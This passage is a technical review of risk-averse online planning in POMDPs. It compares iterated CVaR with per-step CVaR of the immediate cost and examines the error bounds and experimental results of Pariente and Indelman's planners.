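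$Q(b,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ from belief $b$. Its first term is the usual immediate cost averaged over the current belief. The second term replaces the average over possible observations with CVaR, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ only the worst tenth of next beliefs count. At $\alpha = 1$ the equation reduces to the ordinary one for expected cost.

### From insurance to POMDPs

The measure comes from insurance, where CVaR is called conditional tail expectation (CTE). In *The Iterated CTE*, Hardy and Wirch (2004) applied the static measure backwards, one period at a time, from the end of a contract. They used the iterated measure on an equity-linked policy with guaranteed payments at maturity and on death. They also proved that it is coherent and meets the consistency condition in Riedel's *Dynamic coherent risk measures* (2004), under which judgements made at different times can't contradict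 each other.

In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński developed dynamic programming for nested risk measures of this kind, assuming the agent sees the true state. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (Ahmadi, Ono and colleagues, 2019) extends the recursion to POMDPs. No algorithm can find the best policy for every such problem, so the paper limits the agent to a controller with a fixed number of memory states and improves it in rounds of convex optimisation. The method computes the controller in advance, rather than searching from the current belief as an online planner does.

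### Why replanning keeps to the plan

When the robot searches before departure, it gives each future belief the value it would compute on arrival, using the same formula and $\alpha$. CVaR never falls when one of its inputs rises, so a worse action later can't make a plan look better now. The best plan from the start therefore consists of the best plans from each belief along the way. In the blocked-junction example, ICVaR ranks the two routes the same way before departure and at the junction.

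Past costs also do not affect the decision, so a robot that has already incurred high costs does not start taking extra risks because of them, as it may under static CVaR.

An online planner can still change its plan for other reasons. It looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so each new search includes a step that the last one didn't reach, and each search draws new random samples. Planners that minimise expected cost can change their plans for the same reasons.

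### How caution compounds

Suppose a robot on a ramp falls only if its brakes slip, then its backup brakes slip, and then a railing gives way. Each event has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, and the robot observes each as it occurs. The probability of a fall is therefore 1 in 1,000, and a fall costs 100. The alternative is the usual detour, which costs 15.

| Measure | Ramp | Choice |
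|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | Ramp |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1 | Ramp |
| Iterated CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | Detour |

The last figure comes from working backwards. Once the backup brakes have slipped, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of falls, so the value is 100. One step earlier, the worst tenth consists entirely of cases where the backup brakes slip, so the value is again 100, and it stays at 100 back to the start. If each event had a 5% chance instead, the value would halve at each step back, ending at 12.5, and the robot would take the ramp.

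Static CVaR lets the adversary from the previous section increase the probability of a whole path up to tenfold. ICVaR allows a tenfold increase at every step, or a thousandfold over three steps, so the value can depend on as few as 1 in 1,000 paths. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after $k$ random steps the adversary can have raised the probability of reaching a state by a factor of at most $1/\alpha^k$.

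That is an upper bound, and ICVaR is often well below the average of the worst $\alpha^k$ of paths. Du and colleagues give a medical example with $\alpha = 0.05$. A treatment has two stages, and each goes badly with probability 0.01. Two bad stages mean death, with a cost of 1. One bad stage costs 0.5, and none costs 0. The example has three steps, the first with only one possible outcome, so $\alpha^3$ is 1 in 8,000. The average over that worst fraction of paths is 0.9, while ICVaR is 0.2. ICVaR is lower because it also includes the tail average after a good first stage, where the cost is at most 0.5.

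Du and colleagues use the same example to argue that minimizing static CVaR would select another treatment with 25 times the risk of death. They calculate a static CVaR of 0.43 for that treatment and 0.501 for the safer one. But the second figure is based on almost 5% of patients having an outcome with a cost of 0.5, when only 1.98% do. The correct value is 0.2, so minimizing static CVaR also selects the safer treatment. The ramp better illustrates how the two measures can lead to different choices.

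Caution also builds up when a robot faces many separate hazards. For the shift of 50 corridors, each with a 1% chance of a fall, ICVaR is 500 if the robot learns of each fall as it happens, compared with 205 for static CVaR and an expected cost of 50. ICVaR is so high because it assumes bad luck in every corridor, although a shift in which everything goes wrong is extremely unlikely. Devolder and Lebègue (2014), in *Iterated VaR or CTE Measures*, found a similar problem for a pension fund that guarantees a fixed return, where iterated measures can require expensive levels of capital.

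Supporters consider this caution appropriate when a catastrophe is unacceptable, but ICVaR can still accept a small chance of one. If a single step carries a 1% chance of a fall that costs 100, its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 10, so the robot still prefers it to a detour that costs 15. The claim by Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, that ICVaR keeps the agent out of catastrophic states at every point is therefore too strong.

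### Sparse sampling with a CVaR backup

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, brought the measure to online planning in January 2026. Their simplest planner is a version of sparse sampling. From the current particle belief, it evaluates each action as follows:

1. Draw one particle and simulate the action to get an observation.
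2. Move every particle with the same action and reweight it by the likelihood of that observation. This gives one possible next belief.
3. Repeat until there are $N$ next beliefs, and estimate the value of each in the same way, down to a fixed depth.
4. Take the CVaR of the $N$ values and add the average immediate cost.

The planner then picks the action with the lowest result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, step 4 averages the two highest values if there are 20 next beliefs and uses only the highest if there are ten or fewer.

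The tree grows as fast as in ordinary sparse sampling. With 4 actions and 5 next beliefs per action, it has 8,000 beliefs at the third step and about ten trillion at the tenth.

### Changes to POMCPOW and PFT-DPW

For longer horizons, Pariente and Indelman adapted the two tree searches of Sunberg and Kochenderfer. The original versions keep running averages, as POMCP does, and can update each average from its old value, the number of visits and the new total.

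CVaR cannot be updated from its previous value alone. Suppose an action leads to four equally likely beliefs with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The CVaR is 35, the average of the top two. If further search lowers the 40 to 5, the CVaR falls to 25, but a planner that had stored only the 35 could not compute this. Simulated totals are also the wrong input, because the CVaR of whole-path totals is the static measure.

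The new planners therefore store the average immediate cost of each action separately from the values of the beliefs that follow. After each simulation, they work back up the path. At every action, they recompute the CVaR of the values of all the next beliefs and add the average immediate cost. At every belief, they take the lowest value among the actions tried.

The new planners also drop rollouts, the quick runs with a default policy that finish an ordinary simulation, because a rollout produces one total cost, which does not estimate the iterated CVaR of a belief. They instead extend every simulation through the tree to its full depth. Early estimates can then be too optimistic, because an action tried only once has one next belief below it. Its estimated CVaR is that belief's value, which usually misses a danger with a 1% chance.

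Implementers should check the planners' published pseudocode against the definition, because it leaves the discount out of the backup. The POMCPOW version also gives every distinct observation equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable for continuous readings, which almost never repeat, but with the corridor's scanner, a "gap" reading with 25% probability would count as much as a "floor" reading with 75% probability.

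### A new exploration bonus

Ordinary tree searches choose which action to simulate with a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. The inequality does not cover tail averages, so Pariente and Indelman based their rule on their own error bound. With $D$ steps left to plan, the search takes the action with the smallest value of

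$$V(ha) - \kappa \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\delta}\sum_{k=0}^{D-1} N(h)^k\big)}{\alpha\, N(ha)}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability of the underlying bound, and the other symbols are as in POMCP's rule. The bonus grows as $\alpha$ shrinks, because fewer samples fall in the tail and the estimate is less reliable. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 3.2 times as large as at $\alpha = 1$. For agents that see the true state, Du and colleagues had already used a CVaR bonus that grows with $1/\alpha$.

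In their experiments, Pariente and Indelman set $\kappa$ to ten times the range of one-step costs, which makes it more than 2,000 in their LaserTag test, where a successful tag earns 200. If, after 1,000 simulations with five actions, one action had 200 visits and another had an estimated cost 100 higher, the rule would still give the second action about 190 visits. With this setting, the search divides simulations almost evenly among the actions and makes little use of their estimated costs.

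### The error bound

Pariente and Indelman prove bounds for sparse sampling and for the simpler task of evaluating a fixed plan. For a fixed plan, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value exceeds the estimate by no more than

$$\gamma\,\Delta\, F_D \sqrt{\frac{5L}{\alpha N}}, \qquad F_D = \sum_{k=0}^{D-1} \frac{D-k}{\alpha^k}$$

$\Delta$ is the range of one-step costs, $N$ is the number of next beliefs per action, and $L$ is a logarithmic term that grows slowly with $N$. Estimates that are too low are the dangerous ones, because the planner then underestimates the risk. A second bound covers estimates that are too high.

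The horizon factor $F_D$ rises steeply. For three steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 3 + 20 + 100 = 123.

| Steps | α = 1 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 123 |
| 5 | 15 | 12,345 |
| 10 | 55 | about 1.2 billion |

Suppose the cost at each step can vary by up to 100, there is no discounting, and an engineer wants 95% confidence that the three-step estimate is at most 10 too low. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound requires about 3.6 billion next beliefs for every action. Even at $\alpha = 1$ it requires about 550,000, so neither guarantee is practical for a robot with seconds to decide. Pariente and Indelman later described the ICVaR bound as vacuous for small $\alpha$ or long horizons.

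Much of this growth is an artifact of the proof. At each step back towards the root, the proof multiplies the error in the next beliefs' values by $1/\alpha$, even though it already assumes that each of those errors is at most some limit $\theta$. Adding $\theta$ to every value raises the CVaR by exactly $\theta$, so the error carried back is at most $\theta$, not $\theta/\alpha$. With that correction, the horizon factor is 6 for three steps and 15 for five at every risk level, and the requirement in the example drops from 3.6 billion to about 6.4 million. The $\alpha$ under the square root remains because only a fraction $\alpha$ of the samples lies in the tail.

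Results for agents that see the true state support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues study an agent with a simulator that it can start from any state. They prove that the number of samples it needs grows no faster than $1/\alpha^2$, with no exponential dependence on the horizon. Du and colleagues study an agent that has to reach states by acting. They prove that in some problems the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the horizon, because it rarely visits the states that determine the value.

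The two tree searches also have to reach those states by simulating from the root. If each action leads to ten equally likely next beliefs and $\alpha = 0.1$, the worst one determines the CVaR but receives only a tenth of the visits. Three steps down, the belief that matters most receives one visit in 1,000, even if every simulation takes the same actions. The sparse-sampling guarantee doesn't cover these searches. It also takes the particle beliefs as given, so it leaves out the error from approximating the true belief with particles.

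### Tests on LaserTag and LightDark

Pariente and Indelman compared the new tree searches with the originals on two tasks. In LaserTag, a robot with noisy range sensors chases an opponent across a grid with seven dangerous areas, each with a penalty of 5. In LightDark, a robot crosses an open area to a goal, and its position readings are more accurate near light beacons. The reward for reaching the goal is 100, and the penalty for hitting an obstacle is 30. Every planner had 4 seconds per step and searched up to ten steps ahead. The table gives the average estimated ICVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ over 200 episodes; lower is better.

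| Planner | LaserTag | LightDark |
|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 15.06 | 25.73 |
| ICVaR-POMCPOW | 12.47 | 16.72 |
| PFT-DPW | 26.04 | 37.68 |
| ICVaR-PFT-DPW | 16.33 | 18.52 |

The reductions are 17% and 35% for POMCPOW, and 37% and 51% for PFT-DPW. All of them are larger than the statistical uncertainty.

However, the planners were scored on ICVaR, which the new planners minimise and the original planners were not designed to minimise. The paper does not count obstacle hits, steps in dangerous areas or failures to reach the goal, so it shows that the new searches lower ICVaR, but not whether they make the robot safer or how much the extra caution reduces reward. The same authors later compared planners and did count dangerous encounters.

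The score is also a rough estimate. It is calculated over three future steps with five next beliefs sampled at each step, so each CVaR is the highest of five values. Five samples include an outcome from the worst tenth only 41% of the time. In LightDark, the discount of 0.5 per step reduces the penalty for hitting an obstacle three steps ahead from 30 to 3.75. Each belief had only 20 particles, which would miss a 1-in-100 state 82% of the time.

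Some of the improvement may be unrelated to risk. The new planners take the lowest value among the actions at each belief, while the originals include every exploratory move in their averages, and such moves are common with so large an exploration constant. Running the new planners at $\alpha = 1$ would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

### Was it the first?

Pariente and Indelman write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first work on online planning for risk-averse POMDPs. This is true only if "risk-averse" is defined narrowly. ConstrainedZero, a 2024 planner by Moss and colleagues, already searched online while limiting the probability of failure. Online planners that limit the expected total of a second cost date back to at least 2018, although that limit still applies to an average. The January paper cites none of these. Their February paper on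 policy evaluation does cite RAO*, an older algorithm for POMDPs with a limit on failure probability.

RAMCP, a tree search from 2019, guarded against the worst cases in an agent's belief about which model was correct. The safest claim is that the January planners were the first to minimise iterated CVaR online in general POMDPs.

### The average that remains

Pariente and Indelman later pointed out that their own method, ICVaR, guards against bad future beliefs but still averages the immediate cost over the current belief. Ahmadi and colleagues' recursion has the same limitation.

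The robot therefore still enters the corridor at every risk level, as it does under static CVaR of averaged costs. It may behave differently if the engineer changes nothing in the model except the timing of the cost of 100, delaying it by one step until the robot has observed that it fell. The value of the next belief is then 100 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the CVaR of this value is 100, and the robot takes the detour.

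Delaying the cost helps only if the robot finds out what happened. If a cleaning robot has a 10% chance of scratching a floor and no sensor to detect the scratch, its next belief still mixes the two outcomes. The average cost is the same as before, so ICVaR adds no caution.

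## Conditional value at risk of the immediate cost

In September 2026, Pariente and Indelman addressed the gap that iterated CVaR leaves by applying CVaR to the immediate cost. Their method scores an action by its average cost in the worst fraction of the states the robot might be in now. The planner still averages over future observations.

### One changed term

The per-step CVaR cost of an action, and the value of a belief, are

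$$c_\alpha(b,a) = \underset{s \sim b}{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha}\big[c(s,a)\big], \qquad V(b) = \min_a \Big[ c_\alpha(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b^{a,o}) \Big]$$

The second equation is the equation for expected cumulative cost with $c_\alpha(b,a)$ in place of the average $c(b,a)$. At $\alpha = 1$ the two equations are identical.

In the corridor example, entering now has an immediate cost of 100 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 50 at $\alpha = 0.2$, so in both cases the robot takes the detour, which costs 15. The corridor costs less than the detour only when $\alpha$ is above two-thirds. The cleaning robot also becomes careful, because at $\alpha = 0.1$ a 10% chance of a scratch that costs 100 counts as 100, even if no sensor can detect the scratch.

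With a particle belief, the planner computes this cost as follows:

1. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1.
2. Sort the particles by the cost of the action, highest first.
3. Go down the list until the weights add up to $\alpha$, counting only as much of the last particle's weight as is needed.
4. Add up each counted weight times its cost, and divide by $\alpha$.

After a "floor" reading, the three clear particles from the first section each have a scaled weight of 0.3, and the drop particle has 0.1. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the drop particle fills half of the tail and contributes 0.1 × 100 = 10. A clear particle fills the other half with 0.1 of its 0.3 weight, at a cost of 0. The exact CVaR is therefore 10 / 0.2 = 50. A planner that counted the clear particle's whole weight would average over a tail of 0.4 and get 25.

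The robot doesn't abandon its plans under this objective when it searches again, because the objective is an ordinary expected sum in which each belief has a fixed cost. In the blocked-junction example, the long way scores 5 and the corridor scores 10 before departure. At the junction, they score 50 and 100.

### The same choices as a higher penalty

For a single hazard, static CVaR can be equivalent to expected cost with a higher penalty. This equivalence fails in long plans with several uncertain costs, because all the steps share one tail. Per-step CVaR evaluates the tail of each step's cost separately and then takes ordinary averages, so the equivalence holds for whole plans. If a fall is the only uncertain cost and its probability in each step never exceeds 0.1, a planner with $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the same choices as an expected-cost planner that assigns a cost of 1,000 to a fall.

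The choices can still differ once the probability exceeds $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a corridor with a 10% chance of a drop and a corridor with a certain drop both have a CVaR of 100, so a planner whose other options all have a higher CVaR is indifferent between them. An equally weighted average of CVaR and expected cost distinguishes them, giving 55 for the first corridor and 100 for the second. The method works with any coherent risk measure of the immediate cost, including this average.

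### Sums that are too high or too low

Suppose a robot has to cross a row of ten cells. Exactly one cell has a drop, which is equally likely to be in any of the ten, and a fall costs 100. The robot receives no observations, so it doesn't learn when it has fallen, and it continues to the end of the row.

The total cost is always 100. Expected cost, iterated CVaR and the static CVaR of the realised cost all give this total, with expected cost assigning 10 to each cell. Per-step CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ assigns 100 to each cell, because each has a 10% chance of a drop, and so gives a score of 1,000. This score counts the worst state at every cell, although only one cell can have the drop. The robot would therefore accept a bypass costing 900 to avoid a certain loss of 100.

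The score also depends on how the engineer divides the task into steps. If crossing the whole row is one action, its cost is 100 in every possible state, so its CVaR is also 100. The total exceeds static CVaR when the hazard's total probability is larger than $\alpha$. If the row had only a 10% chance of containing a drop, each cell would have a 1% chance and a CVaR of 10, and the total would be 100, the same as static CVaR.

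Per-step CVaR may also underestimate the risk of a whole run when costs at different times are strongly correlated, as Pariente and Indelman warn. It can do so even with a single cost, if the robot knows its state by the time the cost arises. Delaying the cost of a fall until the robot has observed it made iterated CVaR favour the detour, but it makes per-step CVaR favour entering. After the observation the robot is certain of its state, so the cost is exactly 100 or 0, and the planner averages these to 10. An engineer who uses per-step CVaR therefore has to assign each cost to the step in which the robot takes the risk.

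### What has to change in the planner

Pariente and Indelman write that any expected-cost planner can be made risk-sensitive by changing only how it computes the cost. How far this is true depends on how the planner stores its beliefs.

It holds best for PFT-DPW, which simulates whole particle beliefs. In *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025) study planning with costs or rewards that depend on the whole belief, such as a reward for reducing uncertainty. They point out that PFT-DPW needs to compute such a reward only once per node, because the particles in a node never change.

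POMCPOW keeps adding particles to its nodes, so a node's CVaR changes during the search. Suppose the first nine simulations to reach a node all bring clear particles and the tenth brings a drop, all with equal weight. The node's CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ jumps from 0 to 100. A planner that keeps a running average of the costs it has backed up would average nine zeros and one 100 to get 10, the risk-neutral figure. If the share of drops stayed at a tenth, the average would reach 91 after 100 simulations. To avoid such stale values, Benchetrit and colleagues changed POMCPOW's value update to use only the latest estimate for each node. They also found ways to update their rewards incrementally, since recomputing some of them from scratch takes time quadratic in the number of particles.

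POMCP needs a larger change because each of its simulations follows a single state. The CVaR of one known state's cost is just that cost, so replacing the cost with its CVaR would have no effect. DESPOT has a set of scenarios at each node, but it also relies on bounds. CVaR is never below the average, so a lower bound on expected cost remains valid for CVaR, but an upper bound may not.

### Why the search error does not depend on the risk level

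Per-step CVaR takes its tail over particles that the planner already has, not over sampled future beliefs. For a given particle belief, the immediate cost is therefore an exact number. It appears in both the true value $Q$ and the estimate $\hat{Q}$, and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$Q - \hat{Q} = \gamma \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}(b'_i) \Big)$$

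What remains is the error of an ordinary average over $N$ sampled next beliefs, which Hoeffding's inequality covers. For a fixed plan with $D$ further steps and one-step costs that vary by at most $\Delta$, Pariente and Indelman prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is no larger than

$$\Delta\, \frac{D(D+1)}{2} \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2(N^D-1)}{\delta(N-1)}}$$

This bound does not depend on the risk level. In the previous section's three-step example, it requires about 45,000 next beliefs per action, compared with 3.6 billion for iterated CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, or 6.4 million with the tighter proof. A tree with 45,000 branches at each of three levels still has about 90 trillion beliefs at the bottom, so no robot could use the guarantee in practice.

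A similar bound holds for sparse sampling, which must also choose the best action at each belief. Neither bound applies to PFT-DPW or POMCPOW, the tree searches used in the experiments. Pariente and Indelman leave that extension to future work.

### How many particles capture the tail

The risk level also affects the error from using particles in place of the true belief. If 8% of the particles have a drop when the true probability is 10%, the estimated average cost is 8 instead of 10, while the estimated CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 80 instead of 100, an error ten times as large. In general, CVaR can magnify an error in the particles' probabilities by up to $1/\alpha$. Pariente and Indelman prove that this factor applies only once to each step's error, whereas in their bound for iterated CVaR it multiplies from step to step.

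Their theorem requires the particles to reproduce the whole distribution of costs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all cost levels, between the true probability of staying within that level and the particles' estimate. The theorem applies if $\varepsilon$ is below $\alpha$ at every step. With $N_p$ particles, this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

$$2\Big(\Big\lceil \frac{4d}{\varepsilon} \Big\rceil + 2\Big)(D+1)\, \exp\!\Big(-\frac{N_p\,\varepsilon^2}{8d^2}\Big) \le \delta$$

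Here $d$ measures how uneven the weights can be. It is the largest factor by which observations can make a state more probable than it was in the distribution the particles were drawn from. Its best value is 1, which means observations never change the weights. The table shows the number of particles for a search two steps deep and a 5% failure probability.

| Risk level | d | Particles required |
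|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | about 6,800 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | about 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 | about 860,000 |

The value of 2.8 comes from the corridor's scanner, since a "gap" reading raises the probability of a drop from 0.25 to 0.7.

Pariente and Indelman used 200 particles. With that many, even when $d = 1$, the condition guarantees only that the particles' probabilities are within about 53 percentage points of the true ones. The theorem therefore doesn't cover their experiments, and they acknowledge that it requires more particles than they used. Even 6,800 particles wouldn't give a useful guarantee, because $\varepsilon$ would then be about equal to $\alpha$. The two would cancel in the error bound, leaving the full range of possible scores. Limiting the error to a tenth of that range takes about 860,000 particles.

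They call the condition conservative, and a direct calculation for the corridor supports them. With 200 equally weighted particles and $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot enters only if at most two particles have a drop. If the true probability of a drop is 10%, far above the break-even point, 200 particles are plenty, since the robot enters with a probability of about 2 in 10 million. They are too few if the true probability is 2%, which is close to the break-even point. The exact CVaR is then 20, so the robot should take the detour, but it has a 24% chance of entering.

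The estimate also tends to be too low. When the true probability of a drop is exactly 10%, too many drops among the particles can't raise the estimated CVaR above 100, but too few lower it, so the estimate averages about 92 over many sets of 200 particles.

### The September experiments

Pariente and Indelman tested the method on four tasks:

- **LightDark.** This is the beacon task from the January tests, now on a 5 × 5 area. An encounter with an obstacle costs 400 with probability 0.1.
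- **PushPOMDP.** A robot pushes an object across a 7 × 7 area past an obstacle. Hitting the obstacle costs 50 with probability 0.1.
- **ContinuousLaserTag.** This is the chase game in which a step in a danger zone gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 90 otherwise.
- **PacMan.** A player who slips 10% of the time evades two ghosts on a 7 × 7 grid. Running into a ghost costs 100 with probability 0.2.

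The experiments used POMCPOW and PFT-DPW with three objectives each: expected cost, iterated CVaR and per-step CVaR. Each of the six resulting planners ran for 500 episodes per task, with 200 particles, four seconds per step, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a discount of 0.95. Episodes lasted up to 50 steps, or 30 in PushPOMDP.

In the table, the first number is the discounted sum of per-step CVaR costs over an episode, which Pariente and Indelman use as their main score. The number in brackets is the average count of dangerous encounters per episode, such as obstacle hits or steps in a danger zone. Lower is better for both.

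| Task and search | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, PFT-DPW | 777.7 (2.16) | 250.5 (0.97) | 144.8 (0.61) |
| LightDark, POMCPOW | 820.3 (2.28) | 58.6 (0.31) | 87.9 (0.45) |
| PushPOMDP, PFT-DPW | 47.4 (2.83) | 76.8 (3.60) | 21.0 (1.78) |
| PushPOMDP, POMCPOW | 31.2 (2.79) | 22.7 (2.18) | 17.7 (1.66) |
| LaserTag, PFT-DPW | 119.9 (2.38) | 77.6 (1.59) | 12.9 (0.14) |
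| LaserTag, POMCPOW | 188.0 (4.03) | 8.1 (0.02) | 5.4 (0.04) |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | 57.3 (0.73) | 57.5 (0.76) | 39.5 (0.53) |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | 95.6 (0.90) | 43.4 (0.63) | 37.7 (0.57) |

Per-step CVaR reduced dangerous encounters in all eight comparisons with expected cost. The largest reduction was in LaserTag, where POMCPOW's steps in danger zones fell from 4.03 per episode to 0.04. Every planner still caught its opponent in every LaserTag episode and reached the goal in every LightDark episode.

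The comparison with iterated CVaR is closer, but per-step CVaR had fewer dangerous encounters in six of the eight cases. In the other two, both with POMCPOW, iterated CVaR did better in LightDark, and the difference in LaserTag was within the margin of error. Pariente and Indelman write that iterated CVaR achieves such results only with tuning for each environment. However, they tuned all six planners, including their own, separately for each environment.

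### The price of caution

*POMDPPlanners* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) describes the software behind these tests and warns that an agent can have a zero hit rate because it never moved. A milder form of this problem occurs in PushPOMDP. The expected-cost planners got the object to its goal in 64% and 68% of episodes, but the per-step CVaR planners did so in only 33% and 27%. The route to the goal passes close to the obstacle, so the robot often turned aside or gave up.

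Dividing collisions by completed pushes changes the ranking. POMCPOW had 4.4 collisions per completed push with expected cost and 5.0 with per-step CVaR, while PFT-DPW had 4.2 and 6.6. POMCPOW with iterated CVaR had the fewest, at 3.1, and completed 71% of its pushes. An owner who needs the job done would prefer it to either of the new planners.

Pariente and Indelman attribute the drop in completed pushes to the choice of $\alpha$ and expect a larger value to result in more completed pushes, with some loss of safety. That is plausible, but they didn't vary $\alpha$ on this task.

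PacMan has no goal to reach, so any loss from caution appears in the average return. With PFT-DPW, per-step CVaR lowered the return by 9.1 points and prevented 0.20 collisions per episode, a loss of about 45 points for each collision avoided. With POMCPOW, the loss was about 15 points per collision avoided. The penalty for a collision is 20 points on average, so by the game's own scoring, and ignoring discounting, the extra caution was worthwhile with POMCPOW but not with PFT-DPW.

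### Changing the risk level and the number of particles

Pariente and Indelman also varied $\alpha$ and the number of particles for PFT-DPW, on LightDark and LaserTag, with 300 episodes per setting. At $\alpha = 1$, the new version should behave like the ordinary one, and the two did score similarly, with 109.9 and 107.3 on LightDark and 13.6 and 14.6 on LaserTag.

As $\alpha$ fell to 0.01, ordinary PFT-DPW's LaserTag score rose from 14.6 to 167.1, while the new version's stayed near 20 for every $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less. The ordinary planner doesn't use $\alpha$, so its behaviour stayed the same and its score rose only because the score is calculated using $\alpha$. These runs show that the new planner keeps its score low at each risk level, but they don't show how many dangerous encounters it has at each one.

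The new version also scored better than the ordinary one with 50, 100, 200 and 500 particles. On LightDark with 100 particles, they scored 498.0 and 912.6 respectively. In the main test, with 200 particles, the new version scored 144.8, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on the number of particles. On LaserTag, though, both planners did worse with 500 particles, probably because larger beliefs left less time to search within the four seconds.

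### A score that favours the new method

The new planners minimise the main score, and the other four planners do not. Each planner's score is also calculated from the costs in its own particles, so if a robot walks over a drop that none of its particles contains, the score records no danger. The counts of dangerous encounters are better evidence because they record what happened in the simulation.

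Pariente and Indelman also chose the search settings of all six planners to minimise this score. They call this a fair comparison, and it does give every planner the same target, but the expected-cost planners didn't run with the settings that gave them the best expected cost. The tuning was also noisy because each candidate setting had only ten episodes. Judging by the spread in the final results, a ten-episode average for POMCPOW on LightDark has a standard error of nearly 100.

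An appendix to the September paper derives upper and lower bounds on the objective from the true states and actions in recorded episodes, without using any planner's belief. For 500 episodes of 50 steps at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, though, the margin in the upper bound is 87% of the largest possible range of scores. Reducing it to 10% would take about 38,000 episodes. The paper does not report these bounds for the experiments.

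### Random penalties instead of hidden states

The argument for the method concerns danger that the robot can't detect because its state is uncertain, but much of the danger in the tests comes from a random draw. In LightDark, for example, the POMDPPlanners reward function includes the probability that an obstacle does damage. The POMDPPlanners documentation lists LaserTag's danger areas as fixed parameters of the model, so the planner has their locations. It doesn't have the robot's exact position, because the robot gets only noisy range readings in eight directions.

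The theory assigns a single fixed cost to each state and action, but the cost of a step in a LaserTag danger zone is random. If the planner used the average cost, both the cost and its CVaR would be 0 in every state there, and the robot would have no reason to stay out. The planner can react to the loss of 90 only if it draws a separate gain or loss for each particle. With separate draws, about 20 of 200 particles have a loss even when the robot knows exactly where it is, and the estimated CVaR is about 80.

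The proof that search error doesn't depend on $\alpha$ no longer applies directly, because the particles' states don't determine the immediate cost. Making the outcome of each draw part of the hidden state could repair the proof. But the LaserTag result would still mainly show that the planner avoids known gambles. A test closer to the corridor example would have a fixed danger whose location the robot has to infer.

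The random draws may also explain why POMCPOW with iterated CVaR stayed out of the danger zones. That objective averages the immediate cost, and the average in the zones is 0 at every risk level. But many nodes in a POMCPOW tree contain only a few particles, so an unlucky draw can make a next belief look very bad, and the CVaR over next beliefs is computed from the worst of them. PFT-DPW has 200 particles in every node, which would average out most of this noise, and with iterated CVaR it still spent 1.59 steps per episode in the zones.

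### Average returns and the missing comparison

The September paper's extended results give each planner's average return and its average return in its worst tenth of episodes, shown here in brackets. Higher returns are better.

| Task and search | Expected cost | Iterated CVaR | Per-step CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark, PFT-DPW | −96.1 (−463.4) | −49.1 (−290.5) | −30.1 (−186.1) |
| LightDark, POMCPOW | −104.1 (−451.9) | −21.1 (−76.6) | −23.3 (−86.2) |
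| PushPOMDP, PFT-DPW | −13.6 (−51.8) | −17.6 (−62.5) | −15.2 (−33.3) |
| PushPOMDP, POMCPOW | −12.2 (−44.9) | −12.5 (−33.1) | −13.9 (−22.4) |
| LaserTag, PFT-DPW | −13.3 (−67.3) | −6.2 (−60.8) | −6.3 (−20.3) |
| LaserTag, POMCPOW | −1.0 (−83.2) | −5.5 (−11.4) | −4.3 (−11.5) |
| PacMan, PFT-DPW | −5.2 (−43.0) | −7.7 (−48.9) | −14.3 (−42.7) |
| PacMan, POMCPOW | −9.6 (−67.6) | −6.3 (−41.6) | −14.5 (−45.5) |

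Pariente and Indelman write that the per-step CVaR planners have the best static CVaR, the figure in brackets, in all four environments. This is true of the PFT-DPW versions, although the lead in PacMan is only 0.3. But among the POMCPOW versions, iterated CVaR does better in LightDark, LaserTag and PacMan, where its figures are the best of all six planners. The differences are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them, so the two methods seem about equal on this measure. The measure also uses costs averaged over the belief, which leaves out some of the risk from hidden states.

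The LightDark averages are harder to explain. POMCPOW had an average return of −104.1 when it minimised expected cost and −23.3 when it minimised per-step CVaR. An expected-cost planner that searched well would have averaged at least −23.3, because it could have followed the same plan. The masking argument can't explain the gap, because it is about planners that accept danger in return for a better average. This planner had more danger and still had a worse average, which points to a fault in the search or its settings.

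The settings did differ a great deal. Ordinary POMCPOW searched 15 steps ahead, compared with two for the per-step CVaR version. Ordinary PFT-DPW had an exploration constant of about 9,500, compared with 650 for its per-step CVaR version. But the settings may not fully explain the results, because the two versions of PFT-DPW did equally badly in the test at $\alpha = 1$. A larger penalty may also make the search easier. An obstacle has an average cost of 40 but a CVaR close to 400, so under CVaR it stands out more clearly from the noise in a short search.

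Running an ordinary expected-cost planner on LightDark with the penalty raised from 400 to 4,000 could test this. LightDark's obstacles do damage with probability 0.1, which equals the risk level, so that planner would minimise almost the same objective as per-step CVaR. None of the six planners used that penalty, so the LightDark results can't separate the benefit of CVaR from the benefit of a higher penalty.

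## What each risk measure makes an observation worth

In LightDark, a robot gets better position readings if it detours past a light beacon. How far it will detour depends on how much an observation improves its objective. This improvement differs between risk measures, even when the observation can't change what the robot does.

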